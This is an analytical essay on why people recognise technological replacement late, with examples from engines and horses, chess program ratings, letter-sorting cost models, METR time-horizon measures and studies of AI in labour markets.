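# Recognition lag in technological transitions: why replacement is hard to see while the old technology is still the standard

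## What is the argument that technological transitions are recognised late?

A new technology usually takes years or decades to replace an older one, and people who rely on the older technology may treat it as secure for much of that time. *Recognition lag* is the time between when available evidence shows such a shift and when those affected acknowledge it. The argument is that people recognise a replacement late because they judge the new technology by the standard of the old one, and first meet it as an aid to the old one or a version of it. The older examples are railways, telephones and jet engines. In 2025 and 2026 the usual example is artificial intelligence (AI).

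Andy Jones, an early researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, makes this argument briefly in *Horses*, a five-minute talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and published that December. He says engines improved by a steady 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, yet the American horse population collapsed within a few decades. As he puts it, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." Chess programs likewise gained a steady 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, yet went from losing most games against grandmasters to winning most of them in about ten years. Jones then applies the pattern to AI and to his own job, and guesses that people will have much less time than the two decades horses had.

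Tabarrok (2025) had already responded to the comparison that February in *What About The Horses?*, after readers raised it against his claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) would not make human labour worthless.

The AI part of Jones's talk is weaker than the rest. His steady series for engines and chess measure performance, but the one for AI measures spending on data centres, which is about 2 per cent of US GDP a year and doubles every so often. Spending reflects how hard people are trying rather than how well the machines work. His argument about horses also has a gap. The line that they "didn't notice" is a joke, and the horses could have done nothing about it anyway. Owners, breeders and the farmers who grew the oats could have noticed, but Jones says nothing about what they knew. He therefore makes a claim about how displacement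 happens but only suggests one about when people recognise it.

The better source for that second claim is *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), by the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg. He asked why people so often fail to foresee what a successful invention will do, even once they know that it works, and gave several reasons. New technologies arrive in a primitive state. They often need companion inventions that do not exist yet. People also think about them in terms of the technologies they will eventually replace, often as "a mere supplement" that makes up for some weakness in the existing system. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too rough to dig one. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy".

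### The premises

Put together, Jones and Rosenberg supply an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People measure the newcomer against the *incumbent*, the technology, worker or firm that does the job now.
2. While the newcomer is far below *parity*, the point at which it does a given task as well or as cheaply as the incumbent, its progress changes little that people see. It loses the comparison every year, though by less each time.
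3. Near parity the newcomer is good enough for part of the job, and people use it there as an aid to the incumbent.
4. So the evidence that people do notice, such as lost work and lost orders, arrives when they have little time left to respond.

An undated essay, *Step changes from steady progress*, describes the mistake in the second step as calibrating to the flat part of the curve. Because the new technology has performed worse than the old one for so long, the old one feels safe by a wide margin.

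Rosenberg's best example of the first two steps is the jet engine, but it fits them less well than it appears to. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because, by its estimate, a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing piston engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee had misjudged how far the turbine could improve, which is an ordinary forecasting error whatever the measure. It did use the incumbent's measure, but that was not the source of the mistake, since the turbine went on to win by the same measure.

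The third step has a different weakness. Many new machines that help an old trade never replace it, so an observer cannot tell from the help alone whether replacement will follow. The premise explains how a replacement could go unnoticed, but it does not provide a way to recognise one.

The conclusion holds only if displacement is quick once it starts, and steady progress does not guarantee that. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms, and the AI improves smoothly along one of two separate paths. On the first path, the AI gets better at the tasks themselves inside a firm that employs both kinds of worker, and the number of human specialists employed there falls continuously from about 4.6 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). On the second path, the AI agents get better at coordinating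 with one another. All twelve human specialists stay in work until AI-only firms can undercut human-only firms, and then their employment drops to zero in one step.

The researchers present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. Still, they usefully qualify Jones's "sudden" by showing that how sudden replacement seems can depend on the firm. A specialist in the mixed firm gets some warning from the shrinking headcount, while one in the all-human firm would have to watch a rival's costs instead. Even in the mixed firm, replacement is "gradual" only in relative terms, since the last specialist is gone once the AI's task skill has risen by about a tenth.

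### The terms and the five dates

In an invented example, a sorting office employs 100 clerks to read addresses and put letters into the right bags. The clerks are the *incumbent*. In year 0 an engineer demonstrates the *first working device*, a machine that reads typed addresses, slowly and with many mistakes.

In year 8 the machine sorts typed letters as cheaply as a clerk does, so it has reached *parity on some task*. It still can't read handwriting. Cheaper sorting brings in more post of both kinds, and the office hires ten more clerks for the handwritten letters. At this stage the machine is a *complement*, meaning it raises demand for the incumbent. By year 12 most sorting offices own one, which is *wide adoption*.

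In year 15 a new model reads handwriting. The machine is now a *substitute*, meaning that it lowers demand for the incumbent. *Displacement* begins, as the number of clerks in work falls because the machine does what they did. The office stops hiring, so the *flow* of new clerks ends at once, while the *stock*, all 110 clerks in post, shrinks only as people leave. *General acknowledgement* comes in year 17, when the clerks' union says in public that the trade is ending. In year 19 the union opens a retraining school.

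The length of the recognition lag depends on when the evidence is judged to have become convincing. Suppose the machine's maker had published trial results every year, and by year 10 they showed errors on handwriting halving annually. The recognition lag then ran from year 10 to year 17, or seven years, and the *response lag*, the time between acknowledging a shift and acting on it, added two more. A sceptic might reply that a couple of good years do not make a trend and that the results only became convincing in year 13. That would shorten the recognition lag to four years, even though nobody had acted differently.

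Acknowledgement can fall anywhere among the other four dates. The argument holds only if it falls late, close to displacement or after it. Confusing the dates makes this hard to check, because the gaps between them can be very long, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about when a technology "arrived". Rosenberg's figures for electric power in American factories show how long the gaps can be. The dynamo dates from the early 1880s, yet only 25 per cent of factories used electric power in 1910. By 1930 the share was 75 per cent. Electrification began to show up as significant growth in measured productivity only in the 1920s, about forty years after the dynamo.

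The delay between the device's invention and its adoption does not show that factory owners failed to see what was coming. The early adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants. Older factories were laid out around steam or water power and had many years of use left, so their owners had good reason to wait for the buildings to wear out.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the same confusion in predictions about AI. Some forecasters mean the date when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Others mean the date when it is used in widely available products, and still others mean the date when it affects society at large. The report warns decision-makers not to assume that the long historical gaps between these stages will hold for AI. None of the stages marks when people acknowledge the change,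 so anyone who wants to measure recognition has to add that date.

### Where the term comes from

The term "recognition lag" comes from macroeconomic policy, where it means the delay before policymakers know that the economy has turned. The idea goes back to Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which explains why governments that try to smooth out booms and slumps may make them worse. Friedman split the total delay into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. If the total is long enough, stimulus meant for a slump takes effect during the recovery. The first lag could even be negative if officials forecast a downturn accurately and acted before it came, but Friedman did not recommend relying on this, given forecasters' record.

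Later textbooks divide the first lag further. Pearson's *Aggregate Demand and Aggregate Supply* separates a *data lag*, the wait for figures that show the state of the economy, from the recognition lag, which begins once those figures are available. The data lag is not trivial, because revisions to GDP estimates can take a couple of years.

The dating of American recessions gives some idea of the total delay. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body, sets the dates, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists every turning point since 1980 with the date of its announcement. The committee took between 4 and 12 months to announce that a recession had begun and between 8 and 21 months to announce that one had ended. It announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, and the July 1990 peak in April 1991, a month after that recession had ended.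 These figures overstate how long officials were unaware of the turning points, since the committee deliberately waits until the data have settled and no doubt remains. They do show that a careful date is available only after the event.

The distinction between missing data and overlooked data matters when the term "recognition lag" is applied to technology. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a project to measure which skills AI can perform, warns that by the time workforce changes appear in official statistics, policymakers may be responding to a disruption that has already happened. Much of the activity takes place on freelance platforms and in AI assistants, which conventional reporting does not cover. People would then have little time to respond, as the argument concludes, but the cause would be missing data. Better statistics would fix that delay, but not one caused by judging the new technology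 by the standard of the old.

AI policy researchers have developed their own versions of Friedman's scheme. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) distinguishes an observational lag (no widely adopted public framework tracks robot deployment yet), an institutional lag between a verified signal and a response such as regulatory review or retraining, and a distributive lag before support reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Under its definition, the governance lag ends only with an adequate response, not with a public statement, so it can be long even if everyone saw the shift on the first day.

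### What would confirm the argument, and what would refute it

The argument gains support when the affected people act as if nothing is coming, even though the evidence is available. In the sorting office, examples would be young people still entering the trade in year 14, or managers signing a twenty-year lease on a hall full of sorting desks. The argument is weaker if people change course before displacement, for example if applications dwindle in year 12 or clerks start training for other work while their own jobs are still safe.

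Behaviour alone can mislead, though. A sixty-year-old clerk who sees the change coming may stay until the end because the pay is good, and a factory owner who sees it may still run his steam engine until it wears out. Both look the same as people who have noticed nothing. Better evidence comes from private letters, trade papers and commitments that only make sense if the old technology has a long future. The prices of long-lived equipment are also useful, because someone who pays full price for a machine that could run for thirty years is betting that it will stay useful for most of that time.

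It is harder to establish when the lag began. Anyone who says that the evidence "sufficed" in a given year already knows the outcome, which makes it look more foreseeable than it was. Rosenberg, who collected embarrassing failures of foresight, calls it a "mistaken conceit" to laugh at them. In the late 1940s Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. He may well have been right about the machine he was judging, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. It came to matter through optical fibre, but in the early 1960s fibre was not yet good enough to carry a call, so it is hard to see what evidence the lawyers were ignoring.

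Rosenberg's examples have another limit, which he acknowledges. He chose them from innovations of great economic importance, but the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A list of doubters who turned out to be wrong does not show how often doubters are wrong. Measuring that requires a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases. A fair test would decide in advance what counts as enough evidence, such as three years of published results on a steady trend, and apply the same rule to the technologies that failed.

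Critics reject the argument for different reasons. Some hold that people whose livelihoods are at stake often notice the change and quietly adjust well before the numbers fall. Others reply that alarms about replacement are often false, so disbelief is a sensible default. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar view, arguing that AI is developing much as earlier technologies did and that panic is misplaced. Still others accept that there is a delay but think people are slow to act, not slow to notice. On this view, people see the shift clearly enough but either cannot afford to move or find it better to wait.

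## Why can steady improvement look like no change until the old technology is matched?

The argument's second premise is that a new technology much worse than the old one can improve for years with little visible effect. In chess, this follows from how ratings work, so anyone can check it with a calculator.

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

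expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50 per cent each, and a player 200 points ahead expects about 76 per cent. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes the curve as roughly S-shaped. A score can't pass 100 per cent or fall below zero, so the curve has to flatten at both ends.

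Suppose a chess program starts 1,000 points behind a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year, while the grandmaster stays as good as ever.

| Year | Rating gap | Program's expected score | Grandmaster's points for each point the program scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0.3% | 316 |
| 5 | −750 | 1.3% | 75 |
| 10 | −500 | 5% | 18 |
| 15 | −250 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 25 | +250 | 81% | 0.24 |

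The program gains 250 points from each row to the next. But its expected score rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first year, compared with seven percentage points in the year just after parity.

Nobody could see the early gains by watching games against the grandmaster. The program's expected score over a hundred games would be 0.3 points at the start and 1.3 points five years later, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Real matches are much shorter. Regan estimates that all the notable human–computer games of four decades number in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine.

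The last column, by contrast, falls by a quarter every year from the start, so there is evidence of progress even during the flat stretch. Results against a single very strong opponent are a poor way to detect it.

David Levy's chess matches show how poorly wins and losses can track computers' improvement. Levy, an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In April 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, 4–0. In December 1989 he lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought. Four games are a small sample and may overstate the winner's advantage, but someone who followed only Levy's matches would have had no warning in 1984 that a computer would beat him 4–0 five years later.

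### Did grandmasters go from winning 90 per cent to losing 90 per cent in ten years?

Jones says grandmasters went from winning 90 per cent of their games against chess programs to losing 90 per cent between 2000 and 2010, while the programs gained 50 Elo points a year. These figures are inconsistent. An expected score of 90 per cent requires a lead of 382 points, so going from 90 per cent to 10 per cent takes a swing of 763 points, or about 15 years at that rate. Ten years would take a grandmaster from 81 per cent to 19 per cent. Winning 90 per cent of games outright requires an even bigger lead, because expected score includes half-points for draws.

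The historical ratings support his average but not his dates. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another, and in 2000 it calibrated its scale with games against humans. Its top rating rose from 1,827 at the end of 1985 to 3,573 at the end of 2020, almost exactly 50 points a year. But the rise averaged 52 points a year up to 2000, 62 over the next decade and 35 over the decade after that.

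*Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by the AI-progress research project AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in this series up to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten years of normal progress, but one in 2008 equal to about four. Part of that jump was an artefact, because the association switched to faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, arrived.

In 1993, the best program on the Swedish list came within 382 points of a grandmaster rated 2,600. In 2008, the best program was more than 382 points above that grandmaster, 15 years later, as the formula predicts. Jones has the grandmaster winning 90 per cent of games in 2000, but by then the top program was rated 2,607, about level with the grandmaster.

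Jones's ten years do fit the best player in the world. Against someone with Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2,851, the swing ran from the end of 1998 to the end of 2008. But programs gained 78 points a year over that decade, helped by the 2008 jump, so the ten years are inconsistent with Jones's steady 50 points a year.

Results against humans are patchier but show the same trend. In the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between people and programs, the humans took 84 per cent of the points in 1989 and 65 per cent in 1995. In the later matches Regan lists, Deep Junior scored 4.5 out of 9 against the human field at Dortmund in 2000, and programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and with Kasparov twice in 2003. In 2005 a machine called Hydra took 5.5 points out of 6 from the English grandmaster Michael Adams, which left the human share at 8 per cent, down from 84 per cent 16 years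 earlier.

These were different people playing different machines, and the match machines were often faster than those on the Swedish list. Fritz, for example, played Kasparov in 2003 on four 2.8-gigahertz processors, when the Swedish testers were still using a 1.2-gigahertz computer. The faster hardware probably explains why programs drew level with the champions earlier than expected from their listed ratings. Either way, no grandmaster of 2000 could count on scoring 90 per cent against the best programs.

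The essay *Step changes from steady progress* warns that once a new technology gets close to the old one, only "the short crossing" is left. For a typical chess grandmaster, the crossing lasted about fifteen years, long enough to change careers.

### How long did programs take to pass human players in general?

Those fifteen years are for a single opponent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. That period runs from 1957, when a program played at around 800 points, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's peak rating.

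The start and end dates of the crossing are both uncertain. The 800 figure comes from a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another unsourced chart has a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950. The case study on chess trends treats programs as superhuman from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but AI Impacts replies that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Even if either date moved by several years, the crossing would still take four or five decades.

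Jones's claim is consistent with the 49 years, although the two seem to conflict. Going from 800 to 2,902 in 49 years is a gain of 43 points a year, not far from his 50. The durations differ because Jones looked at the range of about 760 points over which one player's results turn around, while AI Impacts looked at the 2,100 points between the weakest and strongest players. Each player is therefore overtaken fairly fast, even though overtaking the whole population takes half a century.

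The longer record of computer chess counts against the idea that steady progress is invisible. A program beat a tournament player rated 1,510 in 1967, a master in 1981, and a grandmaster at a tournament in 1988. People could see this progress if they asked which human players the best program could beat, because the answer changed every decade or so, but not if they only asked whether it could beat the world champion, because that answer stayed "no" for forty years.

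Chess may be an unusually slow case. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range. She knew of few cases where the crossing took only years, and most of those were narrow problems such as arithmetic. She also suggested that future, more general AI might cross the range much sooner if it improved with hardware as human brains seem to improve with size. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of computer hardware, while her very rough estimate for brains was 300 points for a doubling in size. Grace treats both steps of that argument as open questions.

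Go programs improved fairly gradually for years, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. As of September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, but the following March one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Slow progress so far therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining progress will be slow.

The same essay contrasts Grace's data with an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. On that view, an AI that took decades to reach the level of an average person might pass Einstein almost at once. Slate Star Codex found the argument convincing at first but accepted that the record in one field after another contradicted it. Results from games do not settle the question for general ability, because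 a chess beginner mostly lacks training rather than intelligence, so much of the range that programs had to cross consists of what players learn.

### What happens when buyers compare costs?

Most replacement technologies have no rating scale, so buyers compare costs and switch when the new technology becomes cheaper for their own use. The more alike those uses are, the more suddenly the whole market switches.

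The letter-sorting example can be extended from one office to many, using invented figures. A machine sorts a thousand letters for £80 in year 0, and its cost halves every five years. In the first country, all the offices are identical, and clerks do the same work for £10. In the second, offices that pay high wages or handle mostly typed letters break even at a higher machine cost than those that pay low wages or get a lot of bad handwriting. A fifth of the offices break even at each of £40, £20, £10, £5 and £2.50. Every office buys a machine as soon as the cost falls to its break-even point.

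| Year | Machine's cost per 1,000 letters | Identical offices that have switched | Varied offices that have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £80 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | £40 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | £20 | 0% | 40% |
| 15 | £10 | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | £5 | 100% | 80% |
| 25 | £2.50 | 100% | 100% |

Both countries have the same machine and the same typical office, which switches in year 15. But one country changes over in a single year, and the other takes twenty years.

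The length of the change is the number of times the cost must halve to fall from the highest break-even point to the lowest, multiplied by the time each halving takes. Here that is four halvings at five years each, or 20 years. If break-even points ran only from about £11.50 to £8.70, the change would take two years. Faster improvement also shortens it. If the machine's cost halved every year, even the varied offices would all switch within four years.

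The swing in chess results depends on variation too. Arpad Elo, who designed the rating system, assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average that changes slowly. If everyone always played at their average, the stronger side would win every game, and the program's score would jump from 0 to 100 per cent on the day it moved ahead.

We can use this rule to test the claim about horses. Jones says that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. At his rate of 20 per cent a decade, engines improved by only 44 per cent in that time. If nothing else had changed, the jobs of all those horses must have had break-even points within a factor of 1.44 of each other. That is hard to believe, because the horses did work as different as pulling ploughs on farms and delivery carts in towns. Something that Jones's account leaves out must have changed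 faster than the two-century trend in engines, and the price of tractors is an obvious candidate.

Clerks in the two countries also get different warnings. Where offices are identical, no office buys the machine until year 15, so a clerk who wants advance notice has to follow the machine's cost. In the other country, a fifth of the offices have switched by year 5. Clerks in the remaining offices can see this, but they could reasonably conclude that the machine suits only offices with typed post.

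The model is too simple in a few ways. Clerks might accept lower pay, which would move the break-even point and delay the switch, and offices cannot replace their staff overnight. People can also use a cheap machine for work that nobody paid clerks to do. Jones gives an example from Anthropic, where part of his job was answering technical questions from new staff. In 2024 he and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 a month. Then Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later he was getting 80 per cent fewer questions.

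By then Claude was answering 30,000 questions a month, at what he says is a thousandth of his cost. Most of these can't have been questions the old staff used to answer. Even with that price difference, a fifth of his questions still came to people, so the questions weren't all alike. The figures come from inside his company, and he doesn't say how good the answers were.

### Why do people measure the new thing in units of the old?

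Buyers can compare costs only if they know how much of the old technology's work the new one will do. James Watt had this problem when he started selling his improved steam engine in the 1770s. According to a University of Houston essay on horsepower, he planned to profit from a royalty on the coal his engine saved compared with the older Newcomen engines. That made no sense to a brewer whose mill ran on horses, since he had no coal bill to cut.

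Watt measured the power of his steam engines in horses. In The Chronicle of the Horse's account, he estimated that a mill horse pushed with a force of 180 pounds and calculated that it could move 32,572 pounds one foot in a minute, which he rounded up to 33,000. He could then tell the Whitbread brewery that a single engine had the power of 200 horses. According to a University of Bath blog post, the comparison was intuitive at the time because working horses were still a common sight.

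Other new technologies also took their units and names from what came before them. Lamp makers stated brightness in candlepower, early motorists called their cars "horseless carriages", and AI researchers talk about "human-level" systems. In *The Medium Is the Massage* (1967), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described this habit as looking at the present through a rear-view mirror.

A unit borrowed from an old technology measures only what that technology did. Horsepower leaves out the need for coal, which was the one respect in which Watt's engines were worse than horses, according to the University of Bath post. It also hides what horses could never do. No brewer could have harnessed 200 horses to one shaft, so having that much power in one place was new, but "two hundred horsepower" suggests only more horses. The standard itself is also inexact, because the horsepower a real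 horse delivers varies (Jedele, 2022, *Horse Power*).

Chess ratings can hide progress in the same way. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who built the program Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with king and queen against king and rook. Players considered this a standard win and assumed the rook had to stay close to its king. Thompson's computer had worked out every position in advance, and it often sent the rook far away and survived. Browne failed to win. After a lot of study he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last move the rules allowed. Regan dates Belle's first master-level rating to the early 1980s, so Belle was rated far below Browne when it already played this ending perfectly.

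"Human-level" is a worse measure than horsepower because it marks only one point on the scale. It doesn't register improvement below that point, however fast, and it isn't clear which human sets the point. Slate Star Codex suggests that a system at "human level" may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and only match them on average. The 2002 match between Kramnik and the program Deep Fritz, which ended 4–4 with two wins each, looked like this. Kramnik won his games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the program couldn't search far enough ahead to find. He lost one game to a blunder and another after a risky sacrifice. The two sides were good at different things, which is also why a human and a program working as a team could for years beat either alone.

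A unit borrowed from the old technology doesn't always hide progress. Chess programmers borrowed the Elo scale from human chess and used it to place their machines among human players long before those machines could challenge a champion. Regan concludes that the early estimates were basically right and that grandmaster level was in sight before Deep Thought reached it. The scale worked because it had human players at every level, so a program 1,000 points below the top still had opponents it could sometimes beat. Candlepower and horsepower are graded too, but using the best incumbent as the only benchmark hides progress.

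Even with a decade of progress measured on a good scale, experts disagreed about what would happen next. Around 1990 Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon played versions of its program against each other and concluded that searching more moves ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other builders of Deep Thought concluded the opposite and projected a rating of 3,400 from deeper search. Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, beat Kasparov but came nowhere near 3,400, so the result fell between the two projections.

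### Can the choice of scale make progress look steady or explosive?

The chess program in the first table shows how steady improvement can look like no change. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its expected score follows an S-curve, which is nearly flat at first. At 50 rating points a year, its odds of scoring a point grow by a third every year, and over forty years they would grow 100,000-fold. A newspaper could graph any of the three as progress in computer chess, and readers would get quite different ideas of its speed.

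How steady the improvement in Jones's engines looks also depends on the measure. It is steady in percentage terms, but the gains compound, so after 200 years the engine is 38 times as good as it was at the start. Almost a third of that gain comes in the last twenty years. On a linear scale, the engine's output would seem to take off at the end, even without a comparison to horses.

AI measurements raise the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for the next version, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, it added 1.3 to the 8.2 needed to get from one minute to 293. Each doubling corresponds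 to completing about six percentage points more of METR's test tasks, so the update amounted to a gain of about eight points.

These are three versions of one result, related in the same way as the chess scales. METR's method fits the same curve that Elo ratings use, with the logarithm of task length in place of the opponent's rating. So if a model's "rating" rose at a constant pace, its time horizon would grow exponentially.

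Which version is right depends on what people want to know. One reason to use minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour, and a tool that can do a whole day's task may be worth much more than one that can only do an hour's. But the time people need rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls 7 × 8 at once, while a child who hasn't learnt it may take a minute, and few would say that the adult is sixty times as good at arithmetic. Some of the rapid growth in minutes may therefore reflect how human effort increases with difficulty.

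A bend in a graph can also mislead. METR's tests combine very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. This might explain part of the measured acceleration since 2024, though nobody has shown that it does.

The choice of scale affects forecasts of parity but not its date. The chess program in the table reaches parity in year 20 whether its progress is plotted as rating points, expected score or odds. But people who see only the S-curve of expected scores will extend its flat beginning and predict parity much too late, whereas they could have predicted roughly the right year from the start by extending the straight line of ratings.

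## Why does a replacement first look like an assistant?

A new machine usually takes over part of a job before it can do all of it, so it can at first complement the people or animals doing the job and later replace them. Early tractors, for example, worked alongside horses for years.

The sorting office in the earlier example went from 100 clerks to 110 after its first machine arrived, because cheaper sorting brought in more post. Suppose the clerks had spent half their time on typed letters and half on handwritten ones. When the machine took over the typed letters, it left work for only 50 clerks. Handwritten post had to grow to 2.2 times its old volume before the office needed 110.

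Bessen (2015) gives an example of growth on that scale in *Toil and Technology*. Nineteenth-century power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weaving jobs still rose, so the factories' output must have grown more than fiftyfold. His count covers only factory jobs, so it leaves out people who wove by hand at home.

Whether jobs grow depends on the *elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In the simplest case labour is the only cost and the price falls in step with it. If a is the labour needed for each unit and ε is the elasticity, then

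number of jobs ∝ a^(1−ε)

Halving the labour per unit increases jobs by 41 per cent if ε is 1.5 and reduces them by 29 per cent if ε is 0.5. Once a reaches zero, no jobs are left, whatever the elasticity. If ε is 1.5, employment keeps rising as the machine takes over more of the work and peaks just before it takes the last task, so workers would get no warning from the number of jobs. But in practice customers eventually have enough cloth, and jobs then start to shrink while people still do some of the work.

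*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI workers apply for the same positions as people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, but by only 0.3 points when it was 8. AI did about a third of the work in both cases, so the share of work that a machine does is a poor guide to how many people it displaces. When demand was least elastic, reduced hiring accounted for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs that people lost, and layoffs accounted for the rest.

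The remaining work can also become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a product whose quality depends on many tasks multiplied together, so one botched task spoils the rest. Suppose a worker divides a ten-hour day equally among ten such tasks. If a machine takes over one, each of the others gets 67 minutes instead of 60, and the worker does them better. If it takes over nine, the last task gets all ten hours. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay published by the US think tank EIG, Gans points out that this can look like augmentation of the occupation even though it begins with the automation of a task. Better work and higher pay therefore don't prove that the job is safe.

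*AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of an online freelance platform, uses the term "inflection point" for the point at which AI shifts from assisting workers to replacing them. Knowing in advance where that point lies would be useful, but the paper acknowledges that the idea makes no quantitative predictions and that locating the point for each occupation remains an open problem.

People who welcome such a tool may still see the risk. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, workers tended to rate AI favourably when thinking about productivity, even if they knew it might threaten their work in the long run.

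### When does a person checking a machine stop helping?

A common way to use an unreliable machine is to have a person check its answers. Suppose the machine is right with probability m. The person corrects a share c of its errors, but also spoils a share s of its correct answers by overruling them. The person then changes the proportion of right answers by

(1 − m)c − ms

If the person corrects 30 per cent of the errors and changes 2 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones, the results for 1,000 cases are as follows.

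| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change due to the person | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 10 | +14.0 points | 64.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 16 | +4.4 points | 84.4% |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | +1.2 points | 91.2% |
| 93.75% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 0 | 93.75% |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | −0.4 points | 94.6% |
| 99% | 3 | 19.8 | −1.7 points | 97.3% |

The person checks equally well in every row. But a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake, so the person's contribution shrinks and then turns negative. It is zero when the machine's accuracy is c/(c + s), which here is 0.30/0.32, or 93.75 per cent.

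The last column shows why a manager might miss this. The pair keeps getting more accurate after the person has started to do harm, because the machine improves faster than the person's contribution declines. Only a comparison with the machine working alone would reveal the harm, and that comparison would need many cases. At 80 per cent accuracy, the person's benefit reaches twice its standard error (a common threshold for ruling out luck) after about 150 cases, but at 95 per cent the harm takes about 8,500 cases to reach it.

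The model treats c and s as fixed, but either could change and move the break-even point. A checker who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking carefully, and the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to spot. Both effects would lower c, and with it the break-even accuracy. People may also learn to overrule a good machine less often. If they spoiled only 0.5 per cent of its correct answers, the break-even accuracy would rise to 98.4 per cent.

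People could also take only the kinds of case that the machine handles badly, instead of reviewing everything. They would remain useful as long as such cases exist and someone can identify them. In a hospital or a court, someone may have to answer for the result, which is a reason to keep a person involved even if accuracy suffers slightly.

Cost, however, might lead an employer to drop the check while it still does some good. At 90 per cent accuracy, the person has to review 1,000 cases for a net gain of 12 right answers, and the employer may decide that this isn't worth a salary.

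The checker's place in the workflow also matters. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where a firm can give AI several neighbouring steps with no person in between. In this model, the usual rule that each step goes to whoever is comparatively better at it can fail. A person who is still good at a middle step could lose it because keeping them would break the chain.

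### When did people stop being useful to chess computers?

Chess players have played alongside computers as well as against them. In 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a chess program during the games. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

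The match suggests that computer help can narrow the gap between two strong players, although six games is a small sample. Because no program played alone, the match doesn't show whether either player improved on the program's own play.

A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, open to any combination of people and computers, comes closer to a test. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, the machine that beat Michael Adams the same year, was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers at once won the tournament, and Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines' analysis.

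If he is right, people remained useful after computers overtook them. He writes that contests between humans and machines held little interest after 2004 because the machines were too strong, yet a year later the best teams still included people. This fits the checking model, in which a person can be weaker than the machine overall and still correct more mistakes than they introduce.

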